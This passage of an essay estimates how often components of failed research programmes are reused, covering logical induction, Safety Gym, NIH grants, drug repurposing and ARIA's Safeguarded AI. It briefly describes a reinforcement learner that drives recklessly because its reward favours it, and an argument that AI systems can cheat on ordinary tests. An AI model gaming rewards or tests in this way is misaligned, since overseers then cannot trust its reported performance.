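Outside MIRI, logical induction has mostly influenced other theorists. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. A simple prediction market in mathematical statements would pay out when someone proves a statement, so its prices would measure whether the statement is provable rather than whether it is true. MIRI's version avoids this by also allowing for statements that nobody can ever prove. The 2024 paper points out several quirks of MIRI's approach and develops a different framework for betting on questions that may never have a final answer.

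The most practical descendant is a training method for language models. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) treats a model's stated probabilities as prices and looks for bets that make a profit whatever the truth is. Suppose a model gives a claim a 65% chance of being true and a 45% chance of being false. A trader who sells the model one bet on each side, each paying 1 if it wins, collects 1.10 and pays out 1, for a certain profit of 0.10.

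Dragonevskiy found that a trader betting against models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters could make guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training the model against such a trader cut the profit from claims and their negations about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model's probabilities ended up carrying no information. Adding a training term that rewarded the model for matching known facts fixed this without making it less accurate at its tasks. In the largest model, though, part of the improvement came from near-total certainty about most questions. The method does nothing about invented facts, because a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

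Little of this depends on MIRI's algorithm. Dragonevskiy borrowed the idea of limiting what the traders can do, but also credits separate work on the beliefs of reasoners with limited computing power. The argument from guaranteed losses goes back to the 1930s. Logical induction was therefore partly replaceable as a source of ideas, though nobody else seems to have been close to the same algorithm.

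Safety researchers haven't abandoned it either. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, still presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

### Safety Gym

The trial and error in reinforcement learning is dangerous when the errors happen in the real world. Suppose a self-driving car gets a reward of 10 for each trip and a penalty of 50 for each collision. If reckless driving gives it six extra trips and one extra collision a day, it gains 60 and loses 50, so it learns to drive recklessly. The designer could raise the penalty, but it is hard to know in advance how high it has to be.

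In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the penalty for collisions until the robot stays within that rate. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms. Three robots, called Point, Car and Doggo, had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without running into hazards. Each task had two levels of difficulty for each robot, making 18 environments.

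OpenAI's larger aim was to make AI systems safe while they are still learning. In the benchmark's paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected researchers to start training more systems in the real world, because simulators would be too crude for tasks that involve people. They also answered critics who thought constraints merely moved the alignment problem around, since a designer can specify a constraint as badly as a reward. They argued that AI systems could learn constraints from human judgments, just as they can learn rewards. A rule such as "do not physically strike a human" might also carry over from one task to another better than a reward for assembling a particular machine.

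Researchers who study constrained learning quickly adopted Safety Gym. A 2022 survey, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, counted it among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. But the software was hard to install, and the interface that connected it to a physics simulator received no updates after 2021. OpenAI has since archived the code and expects no further updates, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

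Other researchers rebuilt OpenAI's Safety Gym. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept the three robots and several of the tasks, moved them to newer software, and added more robots and some multi-agent tasks. This version is still in use. *CSPO* (2026) tested a new algorithm on nine of its tasks and compared it with methods including PPO-Lagrangian, a baseline from OpenAI's original paper.

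Later researchers rebuilt the tasks again to make them run faster. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) takes some of its tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and runs everything on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster. None of the seven safe-learning methods it tested, including PPO-Lagrangian, was best on every task. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) reimplements tasks from the original Safety Gym to study a problem that comes with this speed. Fast training uses many short stretches of experience, but a limit on collisions usually applies to a whole episode, so the paper develops a way to estimate the episode's total from the short stretches.

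The tasks, the robots and the baseline results lasted, but hardly any of the original code did. As with MATH-500, the value came from many researchers using the same tasks.

Safety Gym also had alternatives. DeepMind had released a set of simpler grid-based tasks in 2017. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) prefers Safe-Control-Gym for the methods it covers, because those methods usually need the equations that govern a robot's movement and Safety Gym's simulator does not expose them. Without Safety Gym, someone else would probably have supplied a common benchmark within a few years, though perhaps with less varied tasks.

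Its contribution to alignment is harder to find. Most of this work concerns simulated robots that avoid obstacles, and nobody has shown that it makes more general AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI hoped to combine constraints with human preferences, and Ji and colleagues mention studies that come close by using safe reinforcement learning to make language models less toxic. But those studies depended more on the general idea of constraints than on Safety Gym's robots.

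### A count of outcomes

The table adds components from the earlier sections that meet the same three conditions. Project Everest fits the rule, although it was a computer-security project and not an alignment agenda. "Used generally" means most known uses are unrelated to safety, and "unused" means no outside use is known.

| Component | Aim of the agenda it came from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Supervising AI systems more capable than people | Used with disputed benefit |
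| Sparse autoencoders | Taking neural networks apart completely | Used with disputed benefit |
| Logical induction | A theory of agents that are part of their world | Used generally, by a few theorists |
| Safety Gym | AI systems that are safe while they learn | Used for another safety purpose, mainly simulated robots |
| Elicit | Supervising AI through factored cognition | Used generally |
| Ought's 51 film-review claims | Supervising AI through factored cognition | Unused |
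| PRM800K | Supervising an AI system's reasoning | Used generally |
| Cumulant propagation | Calculating the risk of catastrophic behaviour | Unused outside ARC's contest |
| Everest's cryptography and parsers | A fully verified replacement for HTTPS software | Used generally |
| Everest's TLS software | A fully verified replacement for HTTPS software | Unused |

Seven of the ten components found a use. Four are in general use, two have a disputed benefit, and one serves another safety purpose.

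Successful components are much easier to find than unused ones, so the true share that find a use is probably below 70%. Dozens of papers cite Safety Gym, while a dataset that nobody downloaded leaves almost no trace. Suppose researchers released 100 components and only 20 found a use. If a search turns up 90% of the used ones and 10% of the unused ones, it finds 18 used and 8 unused. The apparent success rate is then 69%, although the true rate is 20%.

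The selection rule also raises the figure, because it leaves out parts that nobody finished. The table therefore omits MIRI's Visible Thoughts stories, ARC's anomaly detector and structure-finding tools, and ARIA's modelling language. Including those four would lower the share that found a use from seven in ten to seven in fourteen.

The count also gives every component the same weight. Learning from human preferences, which changed how companies train chatbots, adds one to the total, and so does logical induction, which has a handful of known outside uses. An unbiased estimate of the rate would need a complete list of what some group of researchers set out to build, made before anyone knew which parts would catch on.

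## How often parts of unfinished programmes were reused in other fields

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life sciences research, records every grant it awards. These records give a nearly complete list of what US medical researchers set out to do, so economists can count how many of the grants led to something. Their figures include work that achieved its original purpose, so they show how often research in general has unplanned uses, and the rate for failed programmes may differ. Drugs that failed their first purpose are a closer match to failed programmes, but there are far fewer of them to count.

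### Grants and the patents that cite them

Patents cite scientific papers, and papers list the grants that paid for them, so economists can link a grant to a patent even when the two are decades apart. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, by Li, Azoulay and Sampat, did this for 365,380 grants, nearly all that NIH awarded from 1980 to 2007.

| Outcome | Share of grants |
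|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges the grant directly (usually a university's or hospital's patent) | 8.4% |
| A company's patent cites a paper from the grant | 31% |
| A patent on a marketed drug cites a paper from the grant | 5% |

The 31% could be too high, because companies sometimes cite a paper for legal reasons without having used it. It could also be too low, because it leaves out papers that influenced a patent only through other papers, as well as the people a grant trained. Li and colleagues also found that companies' patents cited 35% of the grants aimed at a disease and 30% of the others, so research not aimed at a particular disease was almost as likely to find a commercial user.

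Many of those patents were for the disease that NIH had in mind when it awarded the grant. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured how many were not. To separate the effect of the money from NIH's tendency to fund promising areas, the study used the way NIH awards grants. Each NIH institute covers a disease area and funds applications in order of their scores until its budget runs out. Among the applications closest to the cut-off, a slightly better score did not predict more papers or patents, so winning was close to luck. If more than half of a research area's borderline applications won, the area had received a windfall.

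Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by companies. When they looked at diseases separately, they found 1.4 more patents in the disease the money was meant for and 2.2 more in other diseases. These add up to more than 2.7, apparently because some patents count towards both. The two estimates are imprecise, and a simpler method that ignores the windfalls gives 2.7 and 2.3. With either method, about half of the patents were for a disease the funder had not chosen. For example, a cancer institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos, and the results might also help researchers working on tissue regeneration.

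The 2.7 is a net figure because it counts all the patents in related areas, including those that cite no NIH research. It would have been close to zero if companies had cut their own research in response to the NIH funding. Unlike the 31%, it therefore deals with part of the replaceability problem. But the same $10 million produced only 0.08 patents on drugs that were in late-stage trials or already approved, or about one for every $125 million.

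*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some states automatically add money to these grants, so two technologies with the same federal funding can end up with different totals depending on where the winning firms are based. Using these differences, the paper estimates that for each patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produced three more, many of them in technologies quite different from the ones the grants were for.

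The ratio depends on how closely a patent has to match the grant's topic. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which uses an earlier version of the same research, puts it at 0.5 extra patents with a strict match and 2.5 with a loose one. It also reports that firms in states without grant recipients produced about 0.6 to 0.8 fewer patents in the funded technologies for each one that a recipient produced. Some of the new work therefore replaced work that would have happened elsewhere.

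These spillovers may occur partly because publicly funded inventions are harder for their inventors to keep to themselves. Dyevre (2024) finds that patents from public research rely on scientific papers more than twice as often as private ones do, and are cited by patents in a wider range of fields. Most alignment research is also hard to keep from others, since researchers usually publish it.

But a ratio of three to one is an average, not the chance that any particular grant had an unplanned use. If one grant in twenty led to 60 outside patents and the rest led to none, the average would still be three per grant.

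### Drugs that failed their first purpose

A shelved drug resembles a component of a failed agenda because it is finished and safety-tested but no longer wanted for its original purpose. Some shelved drugs have later been used to treat other diseases. *siRNA Genome Screening Approaches to Therapeutic Drug Repositioning* gives the example of AZT, which researchers developed as a cancer drug in the 1960s and dropped because it didn't work. It later became the first approved drug against HIV. *Polishing the tarnished silver bullet* describes fexinidazole, an antimicrobial that the German company Hoechst abandoned in the early 1980s. A nonprofit took it up in 2005 as a treatment for sleeping sickness, and it is now in use.

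Lists of successes like these don't show how often reuse succeeds. *Filling the gap in CNS drug development* found 203 new uses for 118 drugs, all involving diseases of the brain and nervous system. Regulators had approved 103 of the uses, and the other 100 were still in development. The list leaves out uses that researchers tried and abandoned, so the success rate could be below half.

A US government programme offers a better count. In 2012 the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), part of NIH, persuaded drug companies to list compounds they had stopped developing. Academics proposed new uses, and NCATS paid to test the best ideas. The programme began with 58 compounds, according to Pink Sheet's *NCATS Opens Repurposing Project With 58 Compounds, 17 From Pfizer*. *Polishing the tarnished silver bullet* reports that a new phase in 2014 offered 26. *A public–private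 collaboration model for clinical innovation* (Wegner, Mount and Colvis, 2022) reviews the programme's first ten years.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Compounds on offer at the start | 58 |
| Projects that NCATS funded | 16 |
| Projects that reached tests in people | 11 |
| Projects that led to a late-stage trial | 1 |
| Drugs approved for the new use | 0 |

Four projects stopped because the drug didn't work in animals. The project that went furthest tested ataciguat, a Sanofi drug, on a narrowing of the aortic valve that doctors can currently treat only by surgery. Mayo Clinic's *New drug may reduce need for aortic valve surgeries* reports that ataciguat could significantly slow the disease. Penn Medicine's *CAVS (KATALYST-AV)* describes the next trial, which needs 1,276 participants, so even this project has no final result more than a decade after the programme began.

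One success in 16 is about 6%, but with so few projects the true rate could be from under 1% to about 30%. That one success is under 2% of the compounds first offered. Those compounds were already a select group. Wegner and colleagues mention a large company that reviewed more than 450 compounds for the programme and found only 22 suitable. In DIA Global Forum's *Repurposing Challenges*, an NCATS scientist asks why so few promising candidates have ended up in routine use.

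Reuse depends partly on practical matters. *Compound asset sharing initiatives between pharmaceutical companies, funding bodies, and academia* (Hayes and Nutt, 2019) compares several schemes for sharing compounds, including the authors' own for drugs that act on the brain. Hayes and Nutt had the paperwork for some drugs but no usable supply, and needed a separate grant to have about a kilogram of one compound made again. Researchers also depend on advice from the company that developed the drug, whose staff have moved on to other work. By 2019 AstraZeneca's scheme had led to 31 clinical studies and the UK Medical Research Council had funded 13, but Hayes and Nutt thought it too early to tell whether any would produce a treatment.

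Reuse was also expensive, with each NCATS project costing between $1.2 million and $11.3 million. The programme's standard contracts cut the time needed to set up a collaboration from 9–12 months to 3–4. Several other NIH programmes and some of the companies have since adopted those contracts, which have probably been reused more widely than any of the drugs.

### Loon's lasers and network software

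Looking at individual programmes helps explain why one part survives and another doesn't, which percentages don't show. In 2013 Google announced Loon, a project to provide internet access from balloons about 20 kilometres up. The balloons had no engines and steered by rising or sinking into winds that blew in the right direction. Loon restored phone service in Puerto Rico after a hurricane in 2017 and began a commercial service in Kenya in 2020. Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed it in 2021 because it could not get the costs low enough.

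Loon's engineers had worked on using laser beams to carry data between balloons. A team at Alphabet put similar equipment on rooftops and towers to connect places that were hard to reach by cable. One link crossed the Congo River between Brazzaville and Kinshasa, which are less than five kilometres apart by air but much further by cable. The business, Taara, became an independent company in 2025.

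The second part to be reused was the software that ran Loon's network. Because the balloons drifted, the software had to predict where each one would be and plan which should connect to which. Operators of satellites and aircraft have the same problem. In 2022 Google spun the software out into a company called Aalyria, which had a contract from the US Department of Defense when it launched.

The lasers and the software survived because neither needed a balloon. A laser link needs two points with a clear line of sight, and the software needs a forecast of where things will be. Both solved problems that other people already had. It also helped that Loon failed because of its cost, so its parts still worked, and that Alphabet was willing to pay for years of further development. Taara's team had started adapting the lasers for use on the ground well before Loon closed. If Alphabet had waited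 until then to look for other uses, the engineers who understood the equipment might already have left.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer, which would reason from stored knowledge and eventually converse with people in ordinary language. It spent about 54 billion yen. The plan depended on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules, such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z", and the computer works out what follows. Ordinary computers ran such programs slowly, so the project designed machines with hundreds of processors that could draw many conclusions at once. It also designed a programming language, KL1, and an operating system written in it.

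Most of these parts worked. But by 1992 ordinary computers had improved so quickly that there was little reason to buy a specialised one, and the project was nowhere near a machine that could hold a conversation. The ministry then gave the software away, but few people outside the project took it up. Much of it was written in KL1, a language hardly anyone else used, for machines that nobody could buy. A follow-up project produced a translator that let KL1 programs run on standard computers, but by then most programmers had no reason to learn the language.

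The ideas behind the software were reused more than the software itself. In 1985 Kazunori Ueda, a researcher on the project, designed Guarded Horn Clauses, a small language on which KL1 was based. Each rule has a guard, a test that must succeed before the program commits to the rule. This lets many parts of a program run at once and wait for each other's results without interfering with each other. Constraint Handling Rules, a later language that drew on this family of designs, comes with several versions of the logic programming language Prolog that are still in use.

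The guard survived because anyone could understand it from a few pages and build it into a different system. It was also fairly replaceable, since groups in Britain and Israel were designing similar languages around the same time. The machines and the code had cost far more, but they needed their own platform, and being free did not make up for that.

### Frege's logic

The German mathematician Gottlob Frege wanted to show that arithmetic is nothing more than logic. The attempt collapsed in June 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction. One of Frege's axioms, Basic Law V, implies that for any property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. Russell considered the property of being a set that is not a member of itself:

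1. By Frege's axiom, there is a set R of all the sets that are not members of themselves.
2. If R is a member of itself, it lacks the property that its members must have, so it is not a member of itself.
3. If R is not a member of itself, it has the property, so it is a member of itself.

Frege's system contained a contradiction, from which anything follows, so a proof in it that 2 + 2 = 4 was worthless. Frege proposed a repair in an appendix, but it also turned out to be inconsistent with basic facts about sets.

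The logic that Frege published in 1879 survived. It could handle statements that earlier logic could not, because it allowed "every" and "some" to be combined in any order. For example, "for every number there is a larger one" is true, but "there is a number larger than every number" is false, and they differ only in whether "every" or "there is" comes first. Later systems of mathematical logic can express this difference, as can proof checkers such as Lean.

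Frege's logical notation mostly died out. His formulas branched across the page like diagrams, and logicians preferred the symbols that Russell and the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano used. But the logical structure Frege's notation expressed became the foundation of modern logic. It survived because it didn't rely on Basic Law V, the faulty axiom Frege added only in 1893, so logicians could discard that axiom and keep everything that came before it.

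In the United States, Charles Sanders Peirce and one of his students had worked out a similar treatment of "every" and "some" by 1885, independently of Frege. Without Frege, the basic idea would have appeared about six years later, though probably in a less rigorous form.

A second part of Frege's work survived, but almost nobody noticed for more than sixty years. He had used Basic Law V mainly to prove one principle, that two collections have the same number of things exactly when their members can be paired off, and the rest of his arithmetic follows from that principle. From the 1960s, philosophers pointed out that taking the principle itself as an axiom avoids Russell's contradiction and still gives all of ordinary arithmetic. Frege's main argument therefore needed far less repair than he had thought, but someone had to work out which parts depended on the faulty axiom.

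### A range for the chance of reuse

Loon, the Fifth Generation project and Frege's logic are well known partly because of what happened to their parts, so they can't show how common reuse is. An estimate has to start from the grants and the drugs and specify what counts as reuse. Here, reuse means that people in another field use a finished part of a failed programme within ten years.

The first estimate counts any real use, however small. Companies' patents cited 31% of NIH grants, and about half of the patents that NIH funding produces are for other diseases. If each cited grant had led to a single patent, about 15% of grants would have had a use in another disease. Many grants led to several, so the share is probably between 15% and 31%. The figure for a failed programme should be lower, because reuse in another disease is a much smaller step than reuse in another field, and some of these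 patents came up to 25 years after the grant. Seven of the ten finished components from earlier alignment agendas found some use, which suggests a higher figure, although that count favours successes and includes uses within AI safety. A defensible range is 10% to 40%, with a best guess of about 20%.

Substantial use, in which people come to depend on the part, is much rarer. Patents on marketed drugs cited 5% of NIH grants. One of the 16 NCATS projects led to a late-stage trial, or one in 58 if all the compounds first offered are counted. These figures suggest that between 1% and 10% of parts see substantial use, with a best guess of about 4%.

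Both ranges are judgements, and a careful reader of the same evidence could reasonably move either end. They mostly affect the standalone value in the formula for fallback value, because a component that nobody uses is worth nothing. With a 20% chance of use, a component must be worth 15 to its users to have the standalone value of 3 in the four-part example. The discount for replaceability still applies after that, as does the cost of adapting the component, which was millions of dollars for each of the NCATS drugs.

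Several features of alignment research should raise the chance that its parts will be reused. Software costs nothing to copy. Many fields now use neural networks, so tools for studying them can move between fields, as when biologists used sparse autoencoders on protein models. Researchers can also design a part for general use from the start, as the seL4 team did with the kernel that HACMS later put in aircraft. AI agents can adapt old code to a new system with little effort, which removes the obstacle that kept most of the Fifth Generation software from being reused. However, an agent that can adapt an old tool can often write a new one, so the old tool is also easier to replace.

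Alignment research changes quickly, which makes its parts harder to reuse. Frege's principle was still useful when someone saw its value sixty years later, and an NIH paper can still be useful after twenty, but a dataset made for one generation of language models may be useful for only two years. Some components are also useless without a part that nobody has finished. ARC's estimators, for example, need tools for finding structure in trained networks. And alignment research doesn't seem to have anything like NCATS, which advertised abandoned compounds to people who might want them and paid for the first tests. When an alignment organisation closes or changes direction, its code may stay online, but the people who could explain it to a new user take other jobs.

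These features differ so much between components that a single reuse rate would be misleading. The estimate should be near 40% or higher for a verified library in ordinary C that solves a common problem, and 10% or lower for a tool that requires its own language and makes sense only to people who accept the original theory.

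## Whether funders should count fallback value

In 2024 ARIA set out to show that an AI system could run part of a real operation, such as an electricity grid, with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He hoped it would help persuade rival AI developers to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In his simplified model of their choice, they would agree only if the safe route was short enough and earned more than 5% of the potential value of unconstrained AI along the way.

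ARIA has since dropped much of that plan and kept the tools.

| When | What ARIA did |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Published the original plan and began funding theory teams |
| 2025 | Paid up to five teams for three and a half months to draft proposals for an £18 million machine-learning grant |
| By late November 2025 | Cancelled the grant |
| Early 2026 | Dropped the second phase of projects on physical systems such as grids and supply chains |
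| May 2026 | Moved the £18 million to tools, published a new plan and opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects |

ARIA cancelled the grant because Dalrymple expected AI companies to produce many of the same capabilities anyway. It said it dropped the physical projects for a different reason. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a way of using AI much less risky than open access through a chatbot. This made more sense if developers might keep the riskiest AI from the public, and ARIA concluded that they would not. By May 2026, Ammann also thought timely agreement on gatekeepers was less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

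The new call offers three to six "blue teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security software and prove it correct. One "red team" gets £2–3 million to attack what they build. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for attacks and one for choosing the next target. ARIA planned to notify the winners by 31 July and start work on 1 September. On its programme page, it lists that first call as archived and says it will announce the winners in the coming months. Blue teams can now apply at any time, and ARIA reviews their proposals every quarter. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed a cut-off of 31 October 2026.

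Existing contracts for the tools continued unchanged. In late September ARIA listed at least 11 theory projects as active and at least seven as closed, though some of the closed ones may have finished. HASH, a software company that also models supply chains, now leads the work on how people use the tools. The programme ends in late 2027.

### Which uses ARIA planned

ARIA always meant the tools to be useful in many fields, but it chose their current main use, software security, later. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted one language that could connect models from different fields, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model. His list of possible applications included mobile networks, clinical trials, weather forecasts and aircraft control, but not software security.

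By November 2025 his leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent data over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, which exposes them to attack. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which he co-wrote in 2024, had already used secure logins as an example of how proof tools could secure ordinary software. ARIA had known about this use of proof tools but had not planned to pursue it.

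None of these uses came with an estimate of its value if the main plan failed. Dalrymple thought success in any one of the three parts would make the programme valuable, but he gave no figure. The early earnings did have a figure, the 5%, but the main plan depended on them, and the figure did not measure what would be left if that plan failed.

The security projects may not use ARIA's tools. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann invites applicants to use whatever AI and tooling they can get. A team could write its proofs in Lean with a commercial AI model and never use ARIA's modelling language. A verified firewall built that way might be well worth the money, but it would be the result of a new £20 million project and wouldn't show that the language was worth anything on its own.

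### What counting it can improve

Counting fallback value can change which agenda a funder chooses. In the earlier four-part example, it mattered only because the decision was close, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that anyone can recognise a close decision when the full payoff is so uncertain. Comparing two agendas with the same goal is easier because both have the same full payoff. If they also seem equally likely to succeed, an error in estimating that payoff affects both equally, and the funder can choose the agenda whose parts would be worth more if it failed.

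But they have to be almost equally likely to succeed. If full success is worth 1,000, an extra half a percentage point in the chance of success is worth 5, about as much as all the fallback value in that example.

Counting fallback value also gives funders a reason to ask for designs and licences that let other people use the parts. ARIA's security teams will own what they build, but they must make their specifications and proofs public. If a team takes no steps towards selling or deploying its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code. This is a good rule because it places little burden on a team that is using its software and can let others use abandoned software.

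Designing parts for reuse can hurt an agenda more than releasing them under open licences. Suppose making each part in the example more general raises its standalone value from 3 to 4 but lowers that part's chance of success from 50% to 48%. This raises the agenda's expected value by about 0.6 if the full payoff is 100, but lowers it by about 8 if the full payoff is 1,000. A funder who believes the full payoff is enormous should ask for generality only where it barely reduces the chance of success, as with licences, file formats and documentation.

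A third benefit is that useful leftovers make a programme easier to stop. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple recalls that he hadn't thought of abandoning the £18 million selection so close to the deadline until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. The tools were an obvious place to put the money.

But how ARIA had staged the funding probably mattered more. It hadn't yet awarded the grant and had paid only for a few months of planning, so there was no large team to dismiss or unfinished system to write off. ARIA also gives its programme directors unusual freedom to change direction.

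Fallback value can also make stopping too comfortable. A funder with some useful software to show may never have to admit that the original plan failed. When ARIA cancelled the machine-learning grant, it said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, and six months later it published a substantially different account of how the programme would help. ARIA was open about both changes. Even so, a funder could avoid any doubt by writing down at the start what would count as losing the full payoff.

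### Parts that someone else would build

The most obvious objection is that commercially useful parts will get built anyway. ARIA's rules partly address this, since a new programme should aim for something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". But the rule applies to the programme as a whole, which can still include parts that many others are building, as happened with the machine-learning track.

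Security software could be another. ARIA estimates that a robust defence against purely digital attacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. Large companies therefore have a strong incentive to work on it themselves.

Companies may buy too little protection even when they have their own reasons to buy it. A water company that buys verified software pays the whole cost, but its customers get much of the benefit, so it will probably buy less than the public needs. The chance that others would fund the work anyway is therefore a reason to discount its fallback value, but not to set it to zero.

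The size of the discount depends on which piece a team picks. One of ARIA's example projects concerns WireGuard, private-network software that uses verified code from Project Everest. Other researchers have already verified the exchange in which two devices set up an encrypted connection. ARIA suggests verifying the control plane, which decides which devices may connect to each other and revokes access when someone loses a laptop or leaves the company. It reports that nobody has verified this layer, although much of the practical risk lies there. That makes the project less replaceable than another proof about the encryption. But Tailscale and Cloudflare sell widely used control planes and could pay to verify their own, so a funder should first ask whether they plan to.

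### Projects that sound useful twice

Applicants can describe almost any project as both a step towards safe AI and a useful product. ARIA's estimate of a trillion pounds in annual losses shows how easy this is. A £20 million programme would pay for itself by reducing those losses by one part in 50,000 for one year. Nobody could measure a change that small, and almost any security project could claim it.

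The call encourages such descriptions by stating a preference for projects whose early targets "deliver standalone value" while building the abilities needed for harder ones. This preference is sensible, and both halves of the description may be true. However, the funder now has two hopeful forecasts to check, and an applicant whose main argument is weak can rely on the other.

ARIA partly guards against this. It rejects vague or inflated claims about what a proof guarantees, and projects with no plausible route to deployment. The red team must be independent of the blue teams and can watch their work throughout. These measures test whether the software is secure and whether anyone might adopt it, but not whether it would have existed anyway or whether finishing it makes the harder target easier to reach.

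A funder could also ask for evidence from the other user. HASH and its partners interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before choosing which problems to work on. Interviews are useful for finding out what people need, but people can say a tool sounds helpful without committing to anything. A drug company lending its data or an engineer's time is much better evidence. Similarly, for a security project, a grid operator could agree to run a trial before the grant starts.

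### Drifting away from the hard part

If funders reward parts that would be useful even if the agenda failed, researchers may concentrate on those and put off the part that decides whether the agenda works. From the outside, ARIA's move from power grids to firewalls looks like an example.

ARIA defines purely digital attacks as sending bits through wires to code running on hardware. People can in principle specify everything that code and hardware might do, but they can't do this for a power grid. A team that verifies remote login software will learn a lot about writing proofs at scale but very little about modelling the physical world, which the gatekeeper plan needed most.

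Ammann does describe a path back, in which the programme would move from ordinary software to software checked together with its hardware, then to embedded devices and systems that control physical processes. But the security projects finish in November 2027, a month before the programme ends, so other people may have to take the later steps. Each cycle includes six weeks of building, which also favours targets that teams can finish in that time. ARIA approves each new target, so it could push teams towards harder problems or let them move from one manageable piece of software to another.

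There are good replies to the charge of drift. ARIA has fully funded the tools, and the theory teams are still working on the common modelling language, which was always difficult work. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) describes an arrangement in which many teams of category theorists, who study highly abstract mathematical structures, designed separate formal systems and one researcher was supposed to integrate them, which it calls "a huge job". Dalrymple also had a non-commercial reason for the change. He thought AI would transform society sooner than he had expected, and that work on information technology would give results faster.

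A sympathetic reviewer might find no reason to doubt his explanation, but a team that had drifted toward easier work could offer the same one. Funders can guard against this by giving the hard part its own budget and a test that easier work cannot pass. For ARIA, the test might require a team to model a real power grid and predict disturbances that were not used to build the model, within error limits set in advance. An easier result, such as a verified firewall, would not help the team pass.

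### Whose benefits count

ARIA funds science and technology in general, so it can count the full value of a more reliable supply of medicines. For a donor who gives only to reduce risks from AI, usefulness to drug companies isn't a good reason to fund a proof tool.

The donor can handle this with an exchange rate. Suppose the donor thinks that £1 spent on the best available safety work does as much good as £10 of ordinary economic benefit. A tool that would save drug companies £5 million then counts as £500,000 spent on that safety work. Funders with different exchange rates can therefore assign very different fallback values to the same component, even if they agree on all the facts, so an estimate is of little use to other funders unless it separates safety benefits from economic ones. People who work on AI safety disagree about which kind of benefit security software provides.

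Ordinary benefits can help a safety donor more directly, because the people who receive them may be willing to pay. If a drug company covers a third of the cost of a tool, the donor saves money without having to forecast anything. I think donors should trust that contribution far more than an estimate of the company's future savings. When a tool has a commercial user, asking that user to share the cost is usually better than counting its benefit.

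### Parts that speed up AI

Dalrymple's original plan would have made the tools public by default but kept the machine-learning work in a secure environment, because success would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents. Most of the machine-learning inventions would have been trade secrets, and a board would have weighed the benefits and risks of each release.

ARIA then cancelled the restricted part and expanded the public one, and it now expects AI companies to use the tools to train their models. Some of the strictest precautions in the original plan belonged to the cancelled part. Dalrymple defends this by arguing that proofs are harder for an AI system to cheat on than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Training on proofs might produce models that write more reliable code, but it would probably also make the models more capable, and the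 gain in reliability wouldn't cancel out the gain in capability.

Ammann's plan includes work by social scientists on who should govern the tools and how to limit their harms. That work could improve later decisions, but nobody can withdraw open-source software once other people have copied it. A funder who worries about capabilities should therefore consider each component separately before promising to publish it. Requiring everything to be open raises the fallback value of most parts but lowers it for the few that do harm.

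### What funders ask now

ARIA's security call comes close to counting standalone value. Its success criteria include how important the target is, how exact the specification is, how well the software withstands attack, and whether there is a credible path to adoption. They don't include whether somebody else would have built the same thing, and none of them separately covers what a project would be worth if the wider programme failed.

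DARPA asks people who propose new programmes to answer questions devised by George Heilmeier, its director in the mid-1970s. They cover what the proposers want to do, how people do it today, what is new, who would care, the risks, the cost, the time needed, and the midterm and final tests of success. The question about current practice helps DARPA assess replaceability, and the midterm test gives it a natural point to stop. None of the questions covers what would be left if the programme failed.

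In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after an outside researcher had reviewed MIRI's paper on logical induction very favourably. The paper was a finished component of MIRI's agenda, but it helped win the grant mainly as evidence that MIRI could do good research. In the formula, such evidence raises the estimated chance of success, so a funder who also added it to fallback value would be counting it twice.

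Open Philanthropy also supported Ought, from 2018, because of its alignment research. Elicit, the most valuable result of Ought's work, did not exist until 2021, so no list of components in 2018 could have included it. Any part-by-part estimate of fallback value has this weakness. Some of the value comes from people who notice a better use for what they know, and a funder can only judge whether a team seems likely to do that.

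The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funded ARC's paper on estimators, recruits specialists from fields such as complexity theory and economics. Their results may be useful in those fields, whether or not the institute considers this when it chooses projects.

### A procedure

A funder can estimate the fallback value of a component in five steps:

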